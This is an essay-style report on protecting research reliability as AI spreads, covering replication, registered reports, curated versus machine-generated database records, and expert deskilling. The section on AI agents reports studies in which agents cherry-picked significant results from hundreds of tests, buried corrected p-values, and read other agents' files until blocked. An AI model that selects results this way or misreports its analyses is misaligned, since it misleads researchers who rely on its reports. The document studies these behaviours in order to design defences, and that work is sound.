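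AI can also lower the cost of replication. WashU Medicine (2026) describes LATCH, a system that turns a researcher's typed clinical question into an analysis of electronic health records that others can audit. LATCH won one of the prize's $50,000 awards. Its developers say it replicated findings from 20 published studies on diabetes in three to 15 minutes each. At that speed, 1,000 such findings would take at most 250 hours of computing. The claim comes from the developers' own university, and the times presumably exclude checking that the analysis answers the right question.

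Repeating an analysis on existing records generally seems to be a reasonable test. In Tyner and colleagues' study, 51.4% of papers replicated when the researchers used existing data that the original study had not used, compared with 47.8% when they collected new data. But health records from different places share certain biases. If doctors everywhere give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will look harmful each time a system like LATCH repeats the analysis on another hospital's records. Automated replication could rule out many findings that were flukes of one dataset, so funders could spend their money on the trials and experiments that can test the rest.

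## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

Replication can expose a fluke after publication, but researchers can prevent many flukes by deciding how to analyse their data before they see the results. This matters more now that an AI agent can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon and report the most impressive one.

### How a registered report works

Suppose a team wants to know whether a job-training programme raises employment. In stage 1, they send a journal the question and their methods, including how many people they will recruit and which statistical test they will run, but no results. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the design can answer it. They can also ask for changes while the team can still make them.

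If the plan is good enough, the editor gives it in-principle acceptance, which commits the journal to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the team follows the plan. Before collecting data, the team deposits the plan, materials and code in a registry. Some journals, such as Cortex, make this deposit themselves, according to *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*.

In stage 2, the team adds the results and discussion, and reviewers check that it followed the plan and labelled any extra analyses as unplanned. They can't reject the paper for finding that the programme didn't work. Journals differ in how they treat departures from the plan (*Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution*). If the data already exist, the team must submit stage 1 before looking at them (*Registered reports in forensic science*).

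In simple preregistration, authors deposit a dated plan, but nobody reviews it and no journal promises to publish the result. A team that finds no effect may therefore never publish. Readers also have to compare the plan with the paper themselves. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* warns that they may miss discrepancies that registered report reviewers, who see both versions, would catch. But preregistration takes no reviewer time, so it is much easier to apply to many studies.

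### Whether registered reports give more reliable results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles but only 44% of the registered reports. The researchers suggest that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, false positives or both.

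Part of the gap could arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they doubt or for repeating disputed findings, which would lower the success rate even if the format changed nothing. But this doesn't explain why the standard rate is so high. If half of all hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of true effects and wrongly find 5% of false ones, about 43% of results will be positive. Reaching 96% without selective reporting would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to be large enough to show it. Many negative results have therefore almost certainly been reworked or left out of the standard literature, even if the format accounts for less than the full 52-point gap.

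Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to each review one registered report and one comparison paper, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers in psychology and neuroscience. The registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, with the largest advantage in the rigour of methods and analysis, according to The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021). This study is also observational, so the scores may be higher because more careful researchers choose the format. It also measured reviewers' opinions, and reviewers can rate a paper highly even if its findings are false. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) proposes a trial that would deal with the first problem by assigning studies to the format at random.

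### What happens when an agent can run hundreds of tests

An agent that runs 200 independent tests at the 5% level, with no real effect in any of them, will get 200 × 0.05 = 10 false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This controls false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. The last column below shows the chance of detecting an effect that a single test would find 80% of the time.

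| Tests | False positives on average | Chance of at least one | Corrected threshold | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 0.0025 | 41% |
| 200 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.00025 | 19% |

A team that registers one test keeps the 80%. It can still report the other 199, as long as it labels them exploratory.

Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people took part in fewer leisure activities each month (*p* = 0.019). If the dataset had 20 variables, it would have 190 pairs, and chance alone would produce three or four results that strong. The agent said that it had run every comparison, but a reader who saw only the *p*-value would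 take it much too seriously.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens. They simulated about 100 randomized trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. Each trial recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome, so every statistically significant result was a false positive. They let AI agents explore the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, in 88% and 98%.

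The analyses were mostly sound. When the researchers took analyses that Luna had chosen and ran them on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% came out significant, about as many as chance would produce. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result, and a referee can't detect that by checking the method.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, counting a median of 312 to 378 tests. But the openings of their reports gave the corrected figure for at most a quarter of the significant findings. The count is also unreliable, because an agent counts only the tests it ran, and it would have run different ones on different data. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the same data, it counted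 from 6 to 194 tests.

AI agents do not always search for a positive finding. Gunsilius and colleagues' prompt pushed for one by asking for the most statistically compelling finding in the minimum wage data, but Sonnet did not lead with its smallest *p*-value. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that started with marketable claims but dropped them for negative results, although that study covers only two papers.

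These habits also vary between models. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that agents made to adopt a political or scientific opinion tended to reach conclusions that suited it. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this on the immigration question with an older model, Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna. So a journal can't safely assume that agents will select results or that they won't.

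Reviewers are unlikely to notice that a reported result was selected from many. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Each search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and most human experts found none in 78% of a sample of 40.

### Registering a study that an AI agent will run

An ordinary registration might say that the team will compare employment in the two groups, "adjusting for relevant characteristics". That wording leaves the choice of adjustments open, and an AI agent can try 300 of them where a person might try three. The plan for an AI-run study therefore needs to specify the exact outcome, exclusions and adjustments. The safest way to do this is to have the agent write the analysis code using made-up data with the same columns, register that code, and run it once on the real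 data. If the code breaks, the team can repair it and report the change.

The plan should also state which result would count as support for the hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that prompts biased agents' descriptions of their results rather than their estimates. An agent could therefore run the registered analysis correctly and still describe a weak result as confirmation.

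If the researchers want the agent to explore, they can let it search one part of the data and test its chosen finding on the rest. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used this approach for economic forecasts. It logged the agents' searches, then evaluated the methods they found on data held out from the search. The reserved data provides a reliable test only a few times. If the agent sees each result and tries again, 20 attempts bring the chance of a false positive back to 64%. Reserving half the data also reduces the chance of detecting an effect from 80% to about 51%, so this approach suits large datasets or studies that can collect more data.

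A data archive or the journal should keep the reserved data on a separate system, because telling the agent not to open the data is not enough. *150 Claude agents same data different results* reports that in trial runs of another experiment, agents read one another's reports until the researchers blocked access to the files. The archive or journal should also run the final test itself. Its timestamped log would then show how many times the team had tested a finding.

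A separate system doesn't help if training already exposed the model to the data. In the minimum wage study, Sonnet named the original paper in 18.7% of its logs. A famous public dataset therefore can't serve as unseen data, even if the researchers have never opened it. Data collected after the model's training ended would be safer.

Finally, a journal or registry can limit the number of main hypotheses. With five per study, researchers could test each at a threshold of 1%, which is strict but practical. The limit has to apply to each team as well as each study, or a team could split 200 hypotheses across 200 registrations.

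### How teams can get round registration

A team can run the analysis in secret, see what works and then register it as a prediction. This is now very cheap with public data. At the cost Miao and colleagues report, 20 trial runs would take about $34 and five hours. One sign is a plan with unexplained, oddly specific choices, such as excluding everyone over 67. Another is an unusually high success rate. If registered hypotheses normally succeed 44% of the time, a team has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of ten successes in a row. Such a streak is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove cheating, because some teams test safe ideas. When an archive holds the data, its access log is much better evidence.

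Mass registration can produce false findings without anyone breaking a plan. If a team registers 200 studies of effects that don't exist, it might get about ten positive results by chance and publish only those, each with a valid registration. The sign of this is a large gap between the number of plans a team has registered and the number of results it has reported, so registries need to list both numbers for each team. They could also refuse new plans from a team with too many overdue results, though the team could get around this by spreading its plans across colleagues, as applicants can with NIH's cap on grant applications. Registered reports are harder to exploit because reviewers have to accept each plan and the journal publishes the failures too.

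But this protection depends on reviewers having time, and slow stage 1 review seriously weakens it. If review takes three months and the analysis takes 15 minutes, researchers will be tempted to start early or choose another format. A journal can detect this by tracking how long acceptance takes, how many authors withdraw while waiting and whether any data files predate acceptance. AI can also write plausible plans faster than people can review them, so journals may have to reserve registered reports for findings that someone intends to act on and accept simple preregistration for the rest.

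### Research that registration does not suit

The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* says the format is designed to reward research that tests hypotheses, though researchers may also report unexpected discoveries. The format is poorly suited to work that looks for a hypothesis, such as searching a new dataset for patterns or screening thousands of compounds. It doesn't help with a mathematical proof, which is right or wrong however many attempts came before it. During an outbreak, even a few weeks of stage 1 review may be too long, although researchers can still preregister a plan in an hour. For well-known public data, it is usually too late to register anything credibly.

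Gunsilius and colleagues offer a partial substitute for AI-run analyses. They rerun the agent with the same prompt on many random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They then multiply the reported *p*-value by

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its result looks at least as strong) ÷ (overall chance of choosing it)

In one test, an agent looked for a link between immigration and support for welfare. It was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked at least as strong as the one it found. Correcting for this raised the *p*-value from 0.0123 to about 0.030. In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

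The replay test is worse than registration when registration is possible. When the simulated programme had a moderate real effect, the replay test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The replay test also takes hundreds of reruns, and it can't correct for a researcher who keeps changing the prompt until the agent finds something.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) suggests another approach, in which AI agents analyse the same data in many defensible ways to show which choices change the conclusion. Authors could do this before submission, then either explain why an alternative is wrong for their study or admit that their conclusion depends on the choice. An editor could also commission the analysis and direct referees to the few choices that matter most, but the journal would need a secure system for unpublished data, and someone would still have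 to check the agents' code.

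## Keeping examined and machine-generated records apart in scientific databases

Many researchers take a finding from a database without reading the paper behind it. UniProt, the main public database of proteins, keeps records that specialists have reviewed in one section, Swiss-Prot, and unreviewed, machine-generated records in another, TrEMBL. If it mixed them, neither researchers nor developers who train AI models on the data could tell which records anyone had checked.

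### How a wrong label spreads

Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For most of the others, software looks for a protein with a similar sequence of amino acids and copies its label. This often works, but two very similar enzymes can drive different chemical reactions.

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) describes a mislabeled protein in GenBank NR, a large public archive of protein sequences. The record called the protein a mandelate racemase, but its sequence did not fit that family. It closely matched a different family, the fuconate dehydratases, and had the amino acids that their reaction needs. Eleven other very similar sequences in the archive had the same wrong label. Software had probably copied the label from one to another, although the archive's records don't show the route.

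The third step is training. About 90% of the sequences that GenBank NR called mandelate racemases failed the researchers' tests, so a model trained on those labels would have about nine wrong examples for every right one. It could then misname thousands of new proteins. Nobody has traced these records into a model, but developers do train on unreviewed entries. *Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing* describes a training set that drew on 570,420 reviewed sequences from Swiss-Prot and 251,131,639 unreviewed ones from TrEMBL, a ratio of about one to 440. The developers selected five fields for each protein, such as its name and function, but none shows whether anyone had reviewed the entry.

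Errors build up when software copies labels that were themselves copied. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of curated labels are right, and that copying a right label to a similar protein gives a right answer 90% of the time. Labels copied directly from curated records are then right 89% of the time (0.99 × 0.9), copies of those copies 80% of the time, and a third round of copies 72% of the time. The main benefit of keeping examined and machine-generated records apart is that software can be restricted to copying from records that people have examined.

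### How common wrong labels are

Schnoes and colleagues measured the problem in 37 well-understood families of enzymes. They examined 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to these families. They counted a label as wrong if the sequence didn't fit the broad group (the superfamily) or the specific family, lacked the amino acids that the reaction needs, or was too weak a match.

In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In TrEMBL, GenBank NR and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, the average was 3% to 8% in the best superfamily and over 60% in the worst. Almost none of the sequences deposited in GenBank NR in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. In 85% of the errors, the label named a specific reaction when the evidence supported only the broader group. A database can avoid many of these errors by using the broader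 label until there is better evidence.

The tests seem reliable, since later experiments on 27 of the proteins matched their results in 26 cases. But the study probably exaggerates how much curation helps, because Swiss-Prot contains more of the proteins scientists have studied most. The researchers also chose superfamilies in which similar enzymes do different things, so the rates don't apply to proteins in general.

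Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 proteins from one class of enzymes in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class may be mislabeled. The class is poorly studied, so this rate may not be typical of other enzymes.

AI models inherit some of these difficulties. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) checked a model's predictions for 453 supposedly uncharacterized proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. For 121 of them, UniProt already listed the same function, and 87% of those listings were in the version used to train the model. Matching them is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out an unknown function. The model also made mistakes that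 a curator would avoid, such as predicting a function that *E. coli* is known to lack.

Curated records can be wrong too, and a model can help find the errors. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, which introduced the same model, reports that the model's prediction for an algal enzyme differed from UniProt's label, and that an experiment confirmed the prediction. The model's predictions differed from Swiss-Prot's labels for 26,140 proteins. Many of these differences are probably the model's mistakes, but curators can check them for errors in Swiss-Prot. They couldn't do this if UniProt had overwritten its curated labels with predictions.

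### UniProt's reviewed and unreviewed sections

Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL began as separate databases, and UniProt merged them in 2003 into one database with a labelled section for each, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries on 4 November 2026 (Expasy, *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics*, 2026). TrEMBL had 202,556,314 entries in January, according to UniProt (2026), but has since lost tens of millions.

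*Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* lists the steps that produce a Swiss-Prot entry. Curators merge duplicate records of the same gene and note discrepancies between them. They run prediction programs and check the output, read the relevant papers in full, and compare related proteins. They then link each statement to its source, and the entry gets a final check.

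The human protein SIRT5 shows why curation takes an expert. Early experiments suggested that it removes acetyl groups from other proteins, and biologists believed this for years. In 2011, two studies showed that it mainly removes two other chemical groups. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how curators reconciled the papers. They added the new activities, kept the old one with a note that it may not occur in living cells, and put a warning in the entry for a mouse protein that SIRT5 acts on. They also wrote a rule that passes the new labels to more than 3,000 related entries in TrEMBL, but only if a protein has the amino acids that the new activities require. A version of the protein in the malaria parasite lacks them, so it gets a more general label.

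An entry can be marked "reviewed" in Swiss-Prot without anyone having tested the protein in a laboratory. Only 21.2% of entries have direct evidence that the protein exists, while for 66.9% curators infer its existence from related proteins. Curators also miss some errors, and Poux and colleagues mention one that lasted 20 years in Swiss-Prot and spread to other databases.

In the largest recent change, UniProt (2025) announced that it would restrict TrEMBL, its collection of machine-generated records, mainly to reference proteomes, which are sets of proteins that each represent a species. It would also keep entries with experimental evidence about function or other important data, such as a 3D structure. Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues report in *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (2026) that the rule took full effect with the second release of 2026. Together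 with a new way of choosing reference proteomes, it cut the number of proteins by 43%, while the number of species with a reference proteome rose by 34%. The aim was to remove near-duplicates, so the remaining labels are not necessarily more accurate.

UniProt is also using more AI. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that the database had used a Google language model to name more than 28 million proteins it previously called uncharacterized. UniProt was testing whether LLMs could summarise papers for TrEMBL and to supplement Swiss-Prot entries. If machine-written text enters these reviewed entries, each statement will need its own label, rather than one label for the whole entry.

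### Evidence codes and protein structures

The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, already labels individual statements by the evidence behind them. Curators add an evidence code to each statement they make from a paper, according to EMBL-EBI's *Manual Annotation Efforts*. The code IDA, for example, means that someone inferred the function from a direct experiment, while IEA marks an electronic annotation that no curator has individually reviewed. Users can filter by these codes to see only experimental results.

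A code describes the kind of evidence, which may still be misleading, as it was for SIRT5, where the mistaken belief came from real experiments. The Gene Ontology also has a NOT label for functions that a protein turns out not to have, and curators applied it to SIRT5. Adding the label is more useful than deleting the claim because it warns anyone who finds the old papers.

The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of 3D protein structures, adopted a stricter policy in October 2006, when it stopped accepting purely theoretical models and began requiring that structures be based substantially on experimental measurements. It had already moved its older theoretical models to a separate part of the archive. This left a large set of experimental structures, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

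AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are kept in a separate database from the Protein Data Bank's experimental ones, and it now holds more than 200 million predictions. Since 2022, the Protein Data Bank's American website has shown about a million computed structures beside the experimental ones. It marks experimental structures with a flask icon and computed ones with a computer icon, and searches leave out computed structures unless the user chooses to include them. Each AlphaFold structure has a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid, so users can see which parts of a prediction to distrust.

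AlphaFold also shows that training on machine-generated data can help a model. Its developers used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, masked the low-confidence parts, and trained the final model on a mixture of these predictions and experimental structures. This made the final model more accurate. They could do this safely because they knew which structures were predictions and could test the final model on new experimental ones.

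### GNoME's predicted crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME project had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, and that it considered about 381,000 of them the most stable. These were predictions, made by a neural network that proposed structures and a standard physics calculation that estimated their energy. DeepMind then trained the next version of the network on the results. It reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals.

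A crystal is "stable" if it would not lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds, so the label depends on what else is in the database. That is why the count fell from 2.2 million to 381,000 once the new crystals were compared with one another. This also creates a risk that protein databases don't have, because a calculation that gives an imaginary compound too low an energy can make a real compound look unstable.

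DeepMind published the 381,000 structures as a separate dataset. The Materials Project, a public database of computed properties on which GNoME had trained, later added some of them. It labels their origin, and users can exclude them from searches. It also marks entries as theoretical if they don't match a crystal that someone has made. The records were therefore fairly well separated and labeled, but the announcement had described all the predictions as discoveries.

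In a 2024 paper in Chemistry of Materials, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 381,000 structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some were trivial variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that would make them impractical. They also objected to the word "material", which they reserve for a compound with a demonstrated use. Other chemists pointed out that many predicted structures assign elements to fixed positions, when in real crystals those elements would mix at random across the positions. The A-Lab dispute involved the same problem.

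DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. Those successes show that some predictions are right, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. The critics mostly disputed DeepMind's description of the crystals rather than its calculations, so calling the crystals "candidates" would have avoided much of the argument.

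Materials science has a large curated collection, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, but it charges for access. Anyone can download GNoME's predictions but may need a subscription to check them against known crystals. A funder that wants people to make this comparison could pay for open access to the curated records.

### Choosing how to separate records

Institutions can separate records in several ways, and most databases will need more than one.

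| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate database | Nobody gets predictions by accident | Users have to search twice and may miss useful predictions |
| One database with labelled sections | One search covers everything | Users can ignore the labels or lose them when they copy data |
| Evidence code on each statement | Shows where a claim came from | Treats good and bad predictions alike |
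| Confidence score | Helps to sort good predictions from bad ones | Can be wrong, and doesn't show whether anyone has looked |

Separate databases matter most when developers will train models on the data or when a mistake could hurt someone. For everyday searches, one database that hides predictions by default is probably the best compromise. Each machine-generated record should have both an evidence code, which shows how the record was produced, and a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. Database staff should also test the scores. If people check 100 random predictions with a stated confidence of 90% and only 70 are right, the scores are too high.

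A database also needs a rule for promoting a machine-generated record to the examined section. A reasonable rule would require a named curator to have examined evidence that doesn't come from the model. Agreement between records should not count, because the mandelate racemase records all agreed with one another. Even Mathlib, where a program checks every proof, has people review contributions.

The right to remove or correct a record is harder to arrange. GenBank NR is an archive of what scientists submitted, so the labels belong to the submitters and its staff usually can't change them. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong labels, 96% were unchanged. A new database should require submitters to let curators correct or withdraw a label. It should keep the old version at the same address with an explanation, since papers may cite it. It should also record which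 entry each label came from, so that when a curator corrects one mandelate racemase label, software could flag the eleven copies.

### How copies lose the labels

Even a database that labels its records perfectly may be unable to control how other people copy them. Schnoes and colleagues found proteins labeled "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" in three databases. The label was originally the name of a structural domain that many different enzymes share. Someone had copied it without the word "domain", so it appeared to describe a single enzyme that catalyzes both reactions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily.

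Software can also misread a deliberately vague label. Biologists classify enzymes with four-part numbers and leave the last parts blank if they don't know the exact reaction. *ENZYMAP* cites a study of 135 *E. coli* genes with incomplete numbers, which found that KEGG had wrongly assigned 58 of them to specific reactions whose numbers shared the known part.

Databases can make such losses less likely by putting the review status in the same field as the label, or in the record's identifier, so that anyone who copies one also copies the other. They could also offer the examined records as a separate download. Some developers already choose their data sources carefully. *Developing SCL2205*, which describes a dataset for predicting where in a cell a protein works, used only Swiss-Prot because of its quality checks. Journals could require authors who train a model on a database to state how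 many of the records people had examined.

### Users who need coverage, and curators who lack time

Some researchers would rather have an uncertain record than none. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted the entries affected by UniProt's recent cuts. Of all the entries they counted, including those removed earlier, UniProt was keeping 62.5% for eukaryotes (such as animals and plants), 32.2% for bacteria, 22.6% for archaea and 12.5% for viruses. Archaea are microbes that often live in extreme places, and scientists know many of them only from DNA fragments in the environment.

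A missing record can also cause errors. Researchers often identify the proteins in a sample by comparing measurements with a list of known sequences. If the right sequence isn't on the list, the software may miss the protein or report the closest match instead. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder also found that UniProt planned to remove an entry for a fusion protein that drives a form of leukaemia, because the protein isn't part of a reference proteome. They don't claim this is typical.

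UniProt can reply that near-duplicates slow down searches and that the removed sequences remain in its archive, UniParc. But ordinary searches don't include the archive, and it lacks most of the information about what the proteins do. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder suggest an optional search that covers the archive and clearly labels where each result comes from. This seems better than always including the archive or always excluding it, because people who need the coverage could get it without giving everyone else unexamined results.

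Labeling records does not make up for a shortage of curators. Swiss-Prot grew by 1,446 entries between 28 January and 4 November 2026. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 140 million entries still in TrEMBL would take about 75,000 years. The comparison is slightly unfair because curators also update old entries and never planned to review everything. They choose proteins partly by medical importance and scientific interest, but UniProt's *Prioritizing curation* (2021) also lists funding as a factor. Swiss-Prot may therefore reflect what funders will pay for as well as what users most need.

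Researchers who volunteer help a little. By 2024, they had sent UniProt 3,967 submissions, which led to updates of 3,504 proteins, but a curator still had to review each submission. Curators can improve far more entries by writing rules for software to apply. For SIRT5, careful work on a few papers produced a rule that improved more than 3,000 entries. A mistake in such a rule would affect just as many, so a second curator should check the rule against proteins that laboratories have already tested before software applies it.

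## Keeping experts in practice without AI

Curators, referees and replication teams can judge results for themselves only while they keep the skills to do so. As AI takes over more routine work, they have fewer chances to practise those skills. An institution could set up an expert reserve, a group of specialists it keeps in practice at working without AI. Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades, because pilots spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot but must be able to take over from it.

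### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem and mainly concerns industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore gets little practice, but usually has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it requires more skill than usual.

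Bainbridge describes how operators lose both manual skill and knowledge without practice. An operator who is out of practice makes a process swing back and forth around a new setting, where an experienced one would move it there smoothly, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsiness. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge adds that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors won't have them.

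She recommends a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training because their operators rarely have to step in.

Leonel da Silva and colleagues apply this argument to automated laboratories. They expect young scientists who start their careers there to miss out on knowledge that comes from handling equipment, such as how a pipette feels when something is wrong. Their article is an opinion piece and does not measure any loss of skill.

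### What airlines have to do

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began by urging airlines, in its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. The alert reported a rise in manual handling errors.

Three years later, auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether airlines had followed this advice. According to their report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), FAA officials thought pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data. Of nine randomly chosen airlines, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them. A pilot who tested other pilots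 for the FAA told the auditors that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes.

The auditors asked for standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to a training rule it had adopted in 2013, which gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The auditors replied that the FAA had not shown that the rule would provide enough practice, and left the recommendation open.

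The FAA has since given more detailed advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand. *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the FAA still lists as active, warns that pilots know the standard test exercises too well and advises airlines to add unexpected ones. It also says that a pilot who flies only the last part of an approach by hand has not shown they can manage the whole approach.

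| Practice | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Simulator training in set manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall | Required |
| Flying by hand on ordinary passenger flights | Encouraged; the captain decides |
| Unexpected manual scenarios in training and tests | Recommended |
| A minimum number of manual hours each month | Not required; the FAA advises against quotas unless scientific evidence supports them |

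European rules are no stricter about ordinary flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU aviation regulator EASA, reports that some airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA makes only recommendations, and is more cautious than the FAA about practising on commercial flights.

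A science funder that merely encouraged researchers to work without AI would probably get similarly uneven results. It would need to record how much unaided work they did and test them on it.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. The researchers took away different automated systems and recorded the pilots' errors.

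The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and steer. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. Yet without either system, the group went off course only once in 48 attempts during the arrival phase. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, but that difference could be due to chance.

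The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and three descended below the permitted altitude. The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 noticed something was wrong, but only 11 compared the faulty altimeter with the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

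The findings on diagnosing faulty instruments are more worrying for science than those on steering, because checking a scientific result is more like diagnosis. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. But they tested a small group of volunteers once, with no earlier scores for comparison, so they can't show how much skill each pilot had lost.

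Manual flying skills can fade as well. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, so a reserve can't rely on its members' long careers to keep them skilled.

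The best-known evidence about AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

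This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the decline. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how well both groups do without it.

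### Stars and nuclear weapons

The US Navy began cutting back its training in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate, and had ended the training by 2006. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the US Naval Academy began teaching the subject again in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, helped with the new course. The Navy could recover the skill fairly easily because the methods hadn't changed and other people still knew them.

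Nuclear weapons designers have a harder task, since the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. The laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore instead use computer simulations, data from old tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and they review each other's work. In 2015 Congress created a programme that has staff practise the whole process of designing a weapon, partly so that experienced designers can pass on what they know.

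Without a decisive test, experts may stay confident while their judgment gets worse. The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, was supposed to ignite a fusion reaction by 2012. Simulations had predicted success, but it didn't achieve ignition until December 2022. Designers learned from this failure that their models were wrong. Members of a scientific reserve likewise need to record their judgments and see them tested against new evidence.

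### Designing a scientific reserve

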